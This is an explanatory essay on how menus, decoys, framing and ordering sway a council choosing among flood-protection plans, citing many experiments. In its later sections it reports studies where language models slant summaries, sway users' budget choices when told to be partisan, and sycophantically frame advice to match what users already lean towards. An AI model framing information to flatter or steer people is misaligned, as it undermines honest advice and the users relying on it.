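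These results apply only indirectly to choosing representative plans, because that is a different task from finding one right answer. Picking group winners could make a shortlist worse, because if the best wall and the best floodplain scheme landed in the same group, one would be eliminated in the first round. An ordinary program can find the dominated plans and measure distances exactly, however long the list. A language model is more useful for reading the plans and sorting them by kind, which it can do a few at a time.

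## How the other options on the menu change the choice

A shortlist determines which plans a council can approve, but it can also change how the council judges the plans on it. Suppose the councillors are evenly split between plans B and C. Adding E, which is worse than B in every respect, may win votes for B, while adding D instead may win votes for C.

Most theories of choice rule out at least part of this. The *regularity* principle holds that adding options to a menu can't make people more likely to choose an option that was already there. If menu T contains everything in menu S and more, then for any option x in S:

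chance of choosing x from S ≥ chance of choosing x from T

If half of all councils would choose B from a menu of B and C, no more than half should choose B when E is added.

Violating regularity is not always a mistake. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, mention a diner who never orders the most expensive dish. If the restaurant adds a more expensive one, the diner can order the dish that used to cost the most. Extra options can also provide information. For example, a long list of reservoir schemes may show that local builders know how to build reservoirs.

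### Three effects

In the *attraction effect*, adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option that clearly beats it. Researchers call the inferior option the decoy, the option that beats it the target, and the remaining option the competitor. When E is added to B and C, E is the decoy and B is the target, because B beats E on all four objectives. C is the competitor because it protects more homes than E and destroys less wetland, but costs more and takes longer.

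In the *compromise effect*, an option gains support by being in the middle. On cost, homes and years, C is the middle plan among B, C and D, while B is the middle plan among A, B and C. An engineer who wants C approved could therefore add D to a menu of B and C, and one who wants B approved could add A, without misstating any figures.

In the *similarity effect*, a new option takes most of its support from the option it most resembles. Suppose five councillors favour C and four favour B, and the engineer adds a variant of C that costs £1m more and protects ten more homes. If three of C's supporters stay with C and two switch to the variant, B wins with four votes. This does not violate regularity, because neither original plan has gained support, but it changes the winner. C would win a second vote between the top two plans.

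A plan therefore tends to lose votes when the menu includes a similar option that is a serious rival, and to gain them when the similar option is plainly worse.

### The first experiments

Huber, Payne and Puto asked 153 business students to choose cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets, with each option described by two figures. In one problem, a six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while another, the target, cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The decoy also had a rating of 70 but cost $3.00. Adding a decoy raised the target's share of choices by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoy.

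Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The targets' share was 53%, compared with 56% when the decoys were present. The smaller difference may be partly due to students repeating their earlier answers.

The decoy's position also mattered. Decoys worse than the target only on its weaker attribute added 13 points. Decoys worse only on its stronger attribute, where they fell between the target and the competitor, added 4, and decoys worse on both added 8. Plan E is the third kind, because it is worse than B on homes and wetland, where B is weaker than C, and falls between B and C on cost and years.

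A decoy may work by stretching the range of the options. After seeing a plan that protects 550 homes, people may find the gap between 600 and 800 less striking. But Huber and colleagues found that stretching the range a lot worked no better than stretching it a little, so this probably doesn't fully explain the effect.

A spreadsheet can produce the same effect through arithmetic alone. Suppose the council uses weighted adding with equal weights, and scores each objective from 0 for the worst plan on the menu to 1 for the best. With only B and C, each plan is best on two objectives, so they tie at 0.50. If someone adds E, C stays at 0.50 but B rises to 0.68, because B is no longer the worst on homes or wetland. The council can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale before it sees the menu.

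*Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) tested both attraction and compromise with 372 students. A $1.90 beer got 31% of choices against a single competitor, 43% when a decoy made it look better, and 19% when a decoy made the competitor look better. In the compromise tests, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle than when it was not.

The clearest compromise result came from a choice of calculator batteries, because one of the three listed was unavailable. Students could choose a battery that lasted 12 hours and had a 2% risk of corrosion, or one that lasted 14 hours and had a 4% risk. When the unavailable battery lasted 10 hours and had no risk, 66% chose the 12-hour battery. When it lasted 16 hours and had a 6% risk, 40% did. A report that describes plans the engineer has already ruled out could influence a council in the same way.

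Simonson's explanation is that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can most easily justify. "B beats E on everything" is an easy justification because it holds whatever the listener cares about. Simonson told some students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for their reasons. The attraction effect was about 17 points larger among these students than among those whose choices were confidential, but the compromise effect was hardly any larger. Councillors, who must defend their decisions in public, may therefore be especially susceptible to decoys.

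### How general are the effects?

*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that all three effects reliably change options' shares relative to each other. Attraction and compromise had only a weak effect on an option's absolute share, and only a rise in absolute share violates regularity. For example, if B and C each have 50% and adding D changes the split to 35% for B, 50% for C and 15% for D, C now beats B even though C's share has not risen.

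An earlier meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found that decoys increased the target's share of choices, violating regularity, only when the target was the higher-quality brand. Decoys also took more share from lower-quality competitors than from higher-quality ones. If the council sees C as the better but more expensive plan, a decoy for C may work better than E does for B.

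Researchers mainly dispute whether the attraction effect occurs when people see or experience the options instead of reading numbers. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies. The effect was significant in four of the five cases where the options were described entirely by numbers, and in two of the five that combined numbers with pictures or words. It was not significant in any of the 27 studies where people could directly perceive at least one attribute or learned about it without numbers, for example by tasting a drink or looking at a photograph.

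In one experiment, 791 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33. Some were also offered a decoy, a 28% chance of winning $30. When the probabilities were written as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When the probabilities were shown as shaded parts of a wheel, the share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it.

A decoy can even hurt the option it resembles. When Frederick and colleagues added a spring water with an off-putting name to a choice between two bottled waters, the share of people choosing the other spring water fell from 70% to 52%. This was the only significant case of this *repulsion effect*, so it may be uncommon.

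Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that the attraction effect requires people to notice that one option dominates another and to have no strong prior preference. This may explain some of the failures, since few people are neutral about jelly bean flavours. It explains the wheel results less convincingly. Almost nobody chose the decoy gamble, and people in a related experiment estimated the pictured probabilities accurately, so participants had probably noticed that the decoy was worse.

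Later work supports part of the reply. *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making* found only a weak, non-significant effect with the rectangles that researchers traditionally use. It concluded that the size of the effect depends on how much more clearly the decoy loses to one option than to the other when people compare options in pairs. If people find E about as bad next to C as next to B, E gives B no special advantage.

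The evidence for an attraction effect is strongest when people choose from a table of figures, as a council might. But most experiments used two attributes, and dominance is harder to notice with four. The effect could also be smaller if councillors visit the sites or already know which plan they want.

### Decoys in a crowded plot

*The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic, 2016) used scatterplots to test whether the attraction effect disappears when people have many options. Researchers had expected it to, because people would not notice which options dominated others, but dominance is easier to see in a scatterplot. Each point represented a lottery ticket, with its chance of winning on one axis and its prize on the other. Two tickets were undominated, and between 10 and 20 decoys clustered below one of them.

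The 73 people in the analysis each made 20 choices. When the decoys were near the ticket with the better chance of winning, people chose that ticket 15 percentage points more often than when the decoys were near the other ticket (95% confidence interval 10 to 22). This figure combines the effects of decoys in both positions, so it is not directly comparable with the 9.2 points in the 1982 experiment.

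The analysis also left out the roughly 27% of participants who chose the ticket with the better chance every time and so were evidently unaffected by the decoys. Including them would reduce the average to about 10 points. Still, an optimiser that plots hundreds of flood plans could make people more likely to choose one of the best plans simply by producing many slightly worse versions of it.

### The power to make the only offer

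Whoever sets the menu has power even over people who are immune to all these effects. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed this in 1978 with their *agenda-setter model*, in which one side makes a proposal and the other can only accept it or keep the status quo.

Suppose the town spends £20m on flood protection, the council would ideally spend £50m, and the engineer's department wants £100m. The council prefers whichever amount is closer to its ideal. The status quo is £30m away, so the council will accept anything from £20m to £80m. The department therefore proposes £80m. (The council is indifferent at exactly £80m, so a cautious department might ask for slightly less.)

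When the status quo is below the council's ideal, the most it will accept is

2 × council's ideal − status quo

A worse status quo gives the proposer more power. If the town spent nothing, the council would accept up to £100m, but if it already spent £40m, the council would accept only up to £60m. The department could also gain by exaggerating how bad the status quo is. If it convinced the council that the existing defences were only as good as £10m of spending, it could get £90m.

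A second proposal can reduce this power. Suppose a residents' group that wants to spend £30m can put its own plan to the council. If it proposes £30m, which is £20m below the council's ideal of £50m, the department can't win with more than £70m. The group would rather have £35m than £70m, so it can raise its offer to £35m, which lowers the department's limit to £65m. If both sides keep adjusting their offers, they end up at £50m.

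A second proposer helps only if it wants something different from the first. If it wants £90m, it has no reason to undercut an offer of £80m. A council that asks two AI systems for plans may gain little if the same department wrote the instructions for both.

The model assumes that both sides know what the council wants and that the council can't amend the proposal. If the council could amend it, it would change £80m to £50m. In the model, the department also gains nothing by adding a £120m plan to make £80m look moderate, because the council's preferences are fixed. Adding such options can help the department only if the compromise or attraction effect is real, or if they hide the lack of a good alternative.

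### Two cases from government

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, described such padding in his 1979 memoir *White House Years*. Officials would give the decision-maker several options, but only the middle one was acceptable. Kissinger joked that the classic example was a choice between nuclear war, present policy and surrender.

This doesn't require any bias, though it resembles the compromise effect, because anyone would reject nuclear war and surrender wherever they appeared on the list. The officials' power comes from leaving out other reasonable policies, as in the agenda-setter model. Kissinger's account is good evidence that a senior insider recognised the practice, but not of how common it was or how often it changed a decision. Kissinger was also not a neutral observer, since he controlled much of what reached Nixon.

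Decision-makers can also choose the extreme option. In January 2020, an American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The New York Times reported that military officials had included the killing among President Trump's options without expecting him to choose it. It said Pentagon officials had often offered presidents improbable options to make others seem more acceptable. Trump first rejected the killing and approved strikes on an Iranian-backed militia instead, but chose the killing after protesters attacked the American embassy in Baghdad.

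NBC News reported later that month that Trump had authorised the killing seven months earlier, on the condition that Iranian aggression led to an American's death. If so, the president already knew of the option, and its place on the menu may have mattered less. The first account also relied on unnamed officials, who had reason to distance themselves from a controversial decision.

Neither report can show what Trump would have chosen from a different menu. His first choice is consistent with the compromise effect, but he may also have thought the killing too risky until the embassy attack. To establish the menu's influence, researchers would have to compare similar decisions made with different menus, as experiments do. Still, the case gives proposers a practical reason not to list any plan they would be unwilling to carry out.

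### Countermeasures

The simplest remedy for decoys is to remove dominated options, so that E can't make B look better. But the program that removes them must account for everything the council cares about, and dominated plans can provide useful context. The engineer could put them in an appendix, with a note on which plan beats each one.

*Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations* (Dimara, Bailly and colleagues, 2018) tested two ways of reducing the attraction effect while keeping the dominated options available, using the same lottery tickets. In the first experiment, with 207 people, some saw an orange outline around the undominated tickets. In the second, with 203 people, some had to delete tickets until only one remained. The table shows the attraction effect in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

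| Countermeasure | Ordinary plot | With countermeasure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining undominated tickets | 11 (6 to 16) | 5 (0.7 to 11) | 6 (−1 to 12) |
| Deleting unwanted tickets | 8 (4 to 12) | 1.3 (−1.3 to 4) | 7 (2 to 11) |

The evidence for deletion is stronger, but it took people 14 minutes instead of six and a half. It is also unclear why it worked. The idea was that people would delete the decoys before comparing the two good tickets, but in 65% of trials they deleted a good ticket while at least one decoy remained. Deletion may have helped mainly by slowing people down.

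Removing or outlining dominated options does not prevent the compromise effect, because B, C and D are all undominated. A council could instead compare its preferences across several menus. If it prefers C among B, C and D but B among A, B and C, it learns that its preference between B and C depends on the other options listed. Showing the council all five undominated plans (A, B, C, D and F) would also make it harder for an engineer to choose which plan is in the middle, and would reveal any good plan that the shortlist left out.

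The council could also state its criteria before seeing the menu, but asking what matters is not enough to prevent these effects. Simonson's students rated the importance of each attribute before choosing, and both effects still appeared, though they might have been larger without the ratings.

More exact criteria should work better. A council that has already decided to value each protected home at £80,000 and each hectare of wetland at £200,000 will rank C above B whatever other plans are on the menu. None of these experiments tested whether people keep to such prices once they see the plans. But the council would at least notice if it was about to depart from its prices, and could ask whether it had learned something new or was reacting to the other plans.

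## Describing outcomes: gains, losses, numbers and pictures

Plan C protects 800 of the town's 1,000 at-risk homes and leaves 200 exposed. An engineer can report either number, but the council may like the plan more if it hears how many homes are protected. A *framing effect* is a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes in different words or numbers.

Three kinds of framing could affect the flood decision:

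- *Attribute framing* describes one feature of an option positively or negatively, as in "800 homes protected" or "200 homes left exposed".
- *Risky-choice framing* presents a safe option and a gamble as gains or as losses. Suppose the council must choose between plan B, which will certainly protect 600 homes, and an untested barrier with a 60% chance of protecting all 1,000 and a 40% chance of protecting none. The engineer could instead say that B leaves 400 homes to flood, while the barrier has a 40% chance of letting all 1,000 flood.
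- *Emphasis framing* draws attention to one objective over another, by calling C "the plan that protects 800 homes" or "the £50m plan".

With the first two kinds of frame, readers can work out either description from the other, so a consistent council should choose the same plan whichever one it sees. Emphasis frames give people different information, so someone who changes their mind after hearing that a plan costs £50m isn't necessarily making a mistake.

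A single word can also create emphasis. In *Effects of Patient Portal Message Framing on Treatment Preferences and Expectations*, American adults read a message about a scan of torn knee cartilage. The scan was the same for everyone, but people who read the word "damage" were more likely to want invasive treatment than people who read "degenerative" or a neutral description.

### The disease problem and its replications

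The best-known framing experiment, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group had the same options, described as 400 people dying for certain or a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that about 75% of the first group chose the certain option, while about 75% of the second chose the gamble.

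The effect has held up well, though it is usually smaller than the original gap of about 50 percentage points. A 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 similar studies found that 63% of people chose the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss. In 2022, DeKay and colleagues varied the subject, numbers, probabilities and layout, and found an average gap of about 26 points. A project that repeated the experiment in many laboratories and counted every result found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. A survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of almost the same size.

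A gap of 22 points could arise even if 78 people in every 100 would choose the same option under either wording, so these figures do not mean that most people change their minds. But fewer than 22 people in every 100 can easily decide a council vote.

Expertise offers limited protection against framing effects. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living instead of the chance of dying. Surgery also gained support when people saw life expectancy instead of cumulative probabilities, and when they knew which treatment was which. These last two changes added or removed information, so only the first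 is a pure framing effect. Surgery is the option with an immediate risk of death, so the positive wording made people more willing to take a risk, the opposite of its effect in the disease problem.

The evidence on attribute framing is thinner. Kühberger cites one meta-analysis of 25 studies about food, in which positive wording improved people's attitudes by 0.82 standard deviations but their intentions by only 0.05. "800 homes protected" may therefore make councillors feel better about plan C without changing many votes. Attribute framing also weakens or disappears when people can try the product, but councillors can't try a flood plan. Framing makes the least difference, around 0.1 standard deviations, in messages that urge people to act by describing either the benefits of acting or the harm of not acting.

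### Why wording changes choices

*Prospect theory*, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, supposes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In their 1992 version, the value v of a change x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss

Because the exponent is below 1, each extra home counts for slightly less than the one before. The 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. A later meta-analysis of over 600 estimates put this number at about 1.96.

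Suppose the council counts homes protected. Plan B is worth 600^0.88, or 278, and the barrier is worth 0.6 × 1,000^0.88, or 262, so B wins. If the council counts homes flooded, B scores −439 and the barrier −393, so the barrier wins. The 2.25 plays no part in this reversal, since it multiplies both losses equally. The bend in the curve is enough. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this example leaves out.)

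Kühberger argues that prospect theory cannot explain attribute framing, where the options need not differ in risk. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie offer an explanation that covers both kinds of framing. They argue that speakers tend to mention whichever property is higher than expected, so a person who calls a glass half full probably expected it to be emptier. An engineer who reports "800 homes protected" may likewise be hinting that 800 is a good result. A council that responds to the hint is not being irrational, because the hint is real evidence about what the engineer thinks.

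The framing effect may also arise because the certain option in the disease problem is incomplete. "200 people will be saved" does not state what happens to the other 400, while the description of the gamble gives both outcomes. Kühberger and colleagues found that the framing effect disappeared when they completed the certain option, and also when they removed part of the gamble's description. The value function alone does not predict this. Huizenga and colleagues compared four formal models in 2023 and found that a mixture of them fitted most people best.

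What to do about framing depends on why it affects people. If the wording conveys the engineer's opinion, the council could ask for that opinion directly, but if the wording makes people overlook half of the outcome, the engineer needs to supply the other half.

### One gap, many sizes

Numbers can frame a choice even without adjectives. Suppose the town has 20,000 homes, 1,000 of them at risk, and will pay for the plan over 50 years without interest. The first four rows below all describe the same difference in protection between B and C, and the last two describe the same difference in cost.

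| Measure | Plan B | Plan C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk homes protected | 600 | 800 | 33% more |
| At-risk homes left exposed | 400 | 200 | 50% fewer |
| Share of at-risk homes protected | 60% | 80% | 20 percentage points |
| Share of all homes that are safe | 98% | 99% | 1 percentage point |
| Total cost | £35m | £50m | 43% more |
| Yearly cost per home in the town | £35 | £50 | £15 |

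An engineer who prefers C could accurately report that it halves the number of exposed homes for £15 a year per household. One who prefers B could report, just as accurately, that C costs 43% more and raises the share of safe homes from 98% to 99%.

A relative change such as "half" is uninformative without the starting figure, because going from 4 exposed homes to 2 also halves the number. A count is hard to interpret on its own too, since 200 homes could be most of a village or a tiny part of a city. The council needs the counts and the total number of homes.

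The period matters too. A home with a 1% chance of flooding each year has about a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years, if the years are independent. On a bar chart of homes protected, C's bar is a third taller than B's when the scale starts at zero, but three times as tall when it starts at 500. (Pictures of the plans themselves can mislead in another way, as the drone experiment showed, because people may judge a design by its looks.)

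The size of the numbers may matter even when the proportion stays the same, as with 0.1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation* reports an effect of 1.21 standard deviations for number size, compared with 0.64 for attribute framing and 0.52 for the standard risky choice. One study does not establish that number size matters most, but it is a good reason to use the same denominator for every plan.

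Language models may react differently. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopper based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, treated "25%" and "1 in 4" as equivalent, as it did ratings of 4.8 out of 5 and 9.6 out of 10. But describing a product as kept by nine in ten buyers, rather than returned by one in ten, had the same effect as a 22.3% difference in price.

Giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure when a forecast is uncertain, but ranges can hide a real difference between plans. Suppose B would protect between 350 and 700 homes and C between 500 and 900, depending on rainfall. Both plans would face the same rain. If both low figures come from heavy rain and both high figures from light rain, C would protect 150 more homes in heavy rain and 200 more in light rain. Someone who sees only the overlapping ranges might think B has a fair chance of protecting more homes,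 so the engineer should also give a range for the difference between the plans.

### When a language model chooses the words

Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, had a language model describe instant coffees or hotels to 529 people. Each person chose from four options that matched their stated preferences equally well, and the researchers varied how the model described the greener ones:

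| Description of the greener options | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| No mention of sustainability | 51% |
| Plain fact, such as recycled packaging | 54% |
| The fact's benefit, such as less landfill waste | 69% |
| The fact's popularity with other customers | 67% |

Stating the fact plainly made no clear difference, but stating its benefit raised the share by 15 percentage points over the plain fact. People who read about the benefit also found the choice easier and were just as satisfied with it. The effect was similar for coffee and hotels.

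Some readers may not have known that recyclable packaging reduces landfill, so the description may have given them new information as well as different wording. Participants also saw no prices, so choosing the greener option cost them nothing. A description of plan F's benefits for wildlife might sway fewer councillors once they notice that F protects 300 fewer homes than C.

The effects seem to be smaller for opinions about policy. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on disputed health topics. Compared with seeing no AI summary, reading one about benefits made people's attitudes more favourable by about 0.25 standard deviations, and reading one about harms made them less favourable by about 0.27. The harm summaries also reduced support for related policies by 0.23. The benefit summaries had no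 clear effect on policy support, but the difference in strength between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance.

A conversation gives a model more opportunity to choose what to emphasise. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Americans to act as a mayor and divide a budget among four services. Each participant discussed the budget with a model that the researchers had instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. The model could also make arguments, so framing probably explains only part of the shift.

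Models can also change the framing without being asked. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four small or older models on summarising product reviews and news interviews. The summaries changed the overall tone in about 22% of cases, for example from positive to neutral. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a follow-up in which 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers picked summaries with extreme changes of tone, so ordinary summaries should have a much smaller effect. The university's announcement calls the result "32% more likely", but 32 is the gap in percentage points, and the relative increase is about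 62%.

A model may also fit its framing to the listener. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment on economic and policy choices with 1,500 people, in which the AI system tended to frame its advice to match what they were already inclined to do. Two councillors who lean towards different plans could therefore get differently slanted accounts of the same table.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to give both frames. Kühberger describes an experiment by Druckman in which the certain option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. It is unclear whether using both words ("saved" and "die") or both numbers made the difference, but a council can do both by adding a column to its table for homes left exposed. This takes almost no effort and has the best evidence of any remedy here, at least for choices that involve risk.

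A fixed reporting format describes every plan with the same measures, denominators and time periods. If the council sets the format before it sees the plans, the engineer can't pick the most flattering description for each one, and the wording no longer hints at the engineer's opinion. A poor format would still influence the council. For example, if it reported only the share of all homes that are safe, every plan would look nearly the same.

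The direct evidence for standard formats comes from AI systems. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) asked seven language models for advice on 240 medical, financial, legal and career decisions. Stating the chance of failure instead of the chance of success changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and fewer than 1% of cases switched between yes and no. In a further test, putting the probabilities into a standard form cut the rate of changes from 34.2% to 6.7%.

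Reading more or being alert to bias is less dependable. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students who opened at most one card of extra information showed a 19-point framing gap, while those who opened more showed no clear gap. But the students chose how many cards to open, so those who opened more may already have been less susceptible. In Fisher and colleagues' budget experiment, people who recognised the model's bias were no less influenced by it.

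The council could also ask a second source to restate the plans. A second AI system can introduce a slant, as the summaries did, or repeat one from the first report. In the experiment with information cards, adding cards brought the framing gap within the researchers' 10-point limit in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and number of cards. The council should therefore give the second system the table of figures instead of the first system's prose, and ask for its advice twice, once with the outcomes described as homes protected and once as homes left exposed. If the recommendation changes, the wording is affecting the advice.

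## Order, position and side-by-side comparison

Any report on the flood plans has to put one of them first. An advantage for early options is called *primacy*, and an advantage for late ones *recency*. Several mechanisms could produce them:

- *Stopping early* favours the first place. The satisficing council, for example, picked plan B when it read down the table and plan F when it read up.
- *Endorsement* also favours the first place. People may assume that whoever wrote the list put the best option at the top.
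- *Comparison with the first option* usually favours the first place. If B comes first, C looks like an extra £15m and two more years in exchange for 200 more homes, and people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains. But people may also pay most attention to what is new about each later option, which helps a later option if its new features are mostly good.
- *Memory* favours the last place, especially when people hear the plans read out and vote straight afterwards.

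### Ballots

Elections provide some of the best evidence, because some American states vary the order of candidates' names. Ohio changes the order from one precinct to the next. The political scientists Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick studied 118 Ohio races from 1992 and found order effects in 48% of them. Nearly all of these effects favoured the candidate listed first, who gained 2.5 percentage points on average.

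California uses a lottery to set the order of candidates on the ballot, and Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai analysed its statewide elections from 1978 to 2002. Being listed first made no clear difference to major-party candidates in general elections, but it gained them one to three percentage points in primaries, where party labels do not help voters choose. In non-partisan races, the first candidate gained about three points. Reordering the flood plans should therefore do little to sway a councillor who has a firm view of them, though a three-point effect could decide a close vote.

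These comparisons are convincing only because the order was unrelated to the candidates' popularity. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) reports that the first-listed choice took 70% of the voting power in votes held by online organisations. But if proposers usually list "for" before "against", and rarely propose things they expect to lose, the first choice would win most votes even if order had no effect.

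### Search results and hotels

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) tracked students' eyes while they searched with Google. The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. To test whether the first result was simply better, the researchers secretly swapped the top two for some students and asked judges which result looked more relevant. The table combines the ordinary and swapped pages and counts only cases where a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

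| More relevant result | Clicked the first | Clicked the second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 34 | 2 |
| Second | 15 | 9 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |

Relevance affected the students' choices, but most of these clicks went to the first result even when the second was better. Joachims and colleagues conclude that the students trusted Google's ranking, which is the endorsement mechanism. Stopping early probably contributed too. In an earlier phase of the study, when students clicked the first result, they had already looked at the second only 57% of the time.

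This part of the study had only 22 students, so the exact proportions are uncertain. When the researchers reversed the whole list, students looked further down it and the average position of their clicks moved from 2.7 to 4.0, so they were not following the order blindly.

In a much larger experiment, the travel site Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) analysed their clicks and bookings separately. People were about six percentage points more likely to click a hotel in the top five places than one in 21st place or lower. Around 7% of clicks led to a booking, and this rate was almost identical for the two groups of hotels, differing by 0.01 percentage points with a margin of error of about 0.6.

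Position therefore changed which hotels people clicked on, and so which ones they booked, but had no visible effect on how they judged a hotel after opening its page. A small effect on judgement could still be hidden, because people who click on the 25th hotel may be more determined to book than people who click on the first. Expedia's data also left out every search without a click.

To test why people clicked less on hotels further down the list, Ursu used an advertisement for an unnamed hotel that Expedia often placed in the fifth position. It pushed the next hotel down a place without changing that hotel's rank among the named hotels. People clicked on that hotel less when the advertisement was there. If they had only been treating rank as a sign of quality, the advertisement should have made no difference, so Ursu attributes the effect to the effort of looking further. The thesis valued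 one position at $2.64 on average, and the later journal version of *The Power of Rankings* put it at $1.92.

Under Expedia's usual ranking, hotels near the top also got more bookings per click, as we would expect if Expedia was good at putting suitable hotels first. Similarly, if councils usually approve the first plan in a report, the reason may be that the first plan is usually the best.

Reordering options does not always have a noticeable effect. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, asked 348 people to pick 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from catalogues of 150. The catalogues were in random order, an order ChatGPT chose for a general audience, or an order it personalised. Order did not significantly affect how varied people's choices were. It also had little effect on how unusual they were, although the random and personalised orders differed on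 this measure (p = 0.03).

This is weaker evidence against position effects than it may seem, because both measures could stay the same if a new order led someone to pick one popular comedy instead of another. People also had to choose at least ten items, so they could not stop at the first good one, whereas a council choosing a single plan can.

### Judging one option after another

When people see or hear options in sequence, the last one often does best. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers habitually put off choosing the first things they see. None of the participants mentioned position as a reason, and they described differences in quality that did not exist. Asking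 decision-makers whether order influenced them is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

Wändi Bruine de Bruin found in 2005 that later performers in the Eurovision Song Contest tended to get higher scores, whether juries scored the songs at the end or right after hearing each one. Scores in figure skating championships, where judges mark each skater immediately, showed the same pattern. Better memory for the last performance cannot fully explain these results, since judges who score immediately have little to remember. Judges may start with cautious marks, or notice what each new performer adds.

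Presenting options in sequence can also favour the first one. In a 2009 experiment by Antonia Mantonakis and colleagues, people tasted several samples of the same wine without being told they were identical, and tended to prefer the first. With longer sequences, people who knew a lot about wine also favoured the last. An engineer who presents five plans aloud cannot know in advance which position will help, but has reason to worry that the middle ones will be at a disadvantage.

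### Choosing between two AI outputs

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave programmers two code suggestions, one above the other, in random order. Across 11,604 votes, programmers chose the top one 86% of the time. Accepting it took only the Tab key, while the lower one needed Shift and Tab. Programmers took a median of six seconds to accept the top suggestion, too long for them to be simply pressing Tab by reflex, and nine seconds to accept the lower one. *Grounded Copilot* (2022) describes a programmer who inspected an AI assistant's first suggestion closely and skimmed the rest.

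Other comparisons show much less bias. In *SocialArena* (2026), where people judged short role-playing responses, 43.6% of votes went to option B and 39.2% to option A. Among the votes that picked a winner, B received about 53%, less than three points above the 50% expected if the order was random and had no effect. The judges had detailed criteria and had to justify every choice, which may have reduced the bias, though the researchers did not test this. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people preferred the second of two responses almost exactly half the time, which is evidence of unbiased judgement only if the recorded order is the one people saw.

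AI systems that compare options also have position biases. In the same data, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, chose the second response over 60% of the time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 sets of comparisons by older models, which chose the first text from 11% to 92% of the time, depending on the set. In the median set, the choice depended on the order in 40% of the comparisons. A council that asks an AI system to compare B with C should ask again with the plans reversed, and treat the comparison as undecided if the answer changes.

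### Correcting for order

*Counterbalancing* means showing each option equally often in each position. Suppose a town surveys residents about plans B and C. Half see B first, and 62% of them choose it. The other half see B second, and 48% of them choose it. Then:

order-balanced share = (62% + 48%) / 2 = 55%

position shift = (62% − 48%) / 2 = 7 percentage points

Being first adds seven points to B's balanced share, and being second takes seven away. If everyone had seen C first, C would have won by 52% to 48%.

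If the two groups differ in size, the town should average their percentages instead of pooling the votes. If 200 people saw B first and 100 saw it second, pooling would give B 57.3%. The groups also need to be fairly large. With 100 people in each, a gap of 14 points is only just distinguishable from chance, so a dozen councillors would be too few to measure it.

The balanced share can hide how much order matters. If nobody favours the second position, these figures imply that 48% of residents would choose B and 38% would choose C in either order, while 14% would choose whichever came first. But if every resident simply chose the first plan, B's balanced share would be 50%, the same as if residents had judged the plans carefully and split evenly. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* makes the same point about AI judges. The town should therefore report the shift as well as the share. By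 the same reasoning, the 86% in *Copilot Arena* implies that about 72% of votes would have gone to whichever suggestion came first, though many of those suggestions may have been nearly identical.

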